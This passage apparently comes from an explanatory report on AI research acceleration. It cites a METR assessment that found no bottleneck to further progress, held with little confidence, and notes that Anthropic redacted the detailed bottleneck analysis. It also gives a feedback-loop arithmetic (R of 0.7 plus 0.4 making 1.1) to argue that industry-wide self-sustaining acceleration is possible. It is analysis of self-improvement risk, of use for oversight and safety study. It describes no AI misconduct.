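METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the following 12 months. But it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data. Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis of these possible bottlenecks.

Measurements of one company can also miss part of the loop, because companies learn from one another's papers, hire one another's staff and use the same tools. Suppose two similar companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own improvements and gain another 0.4 from the other's. Neither loop would sustain itself alone, but together they have an R of 1.1. Acceleration across the industry could therefore be self-sustaining even if Anthropic's internal loop were found to be below the threshold.
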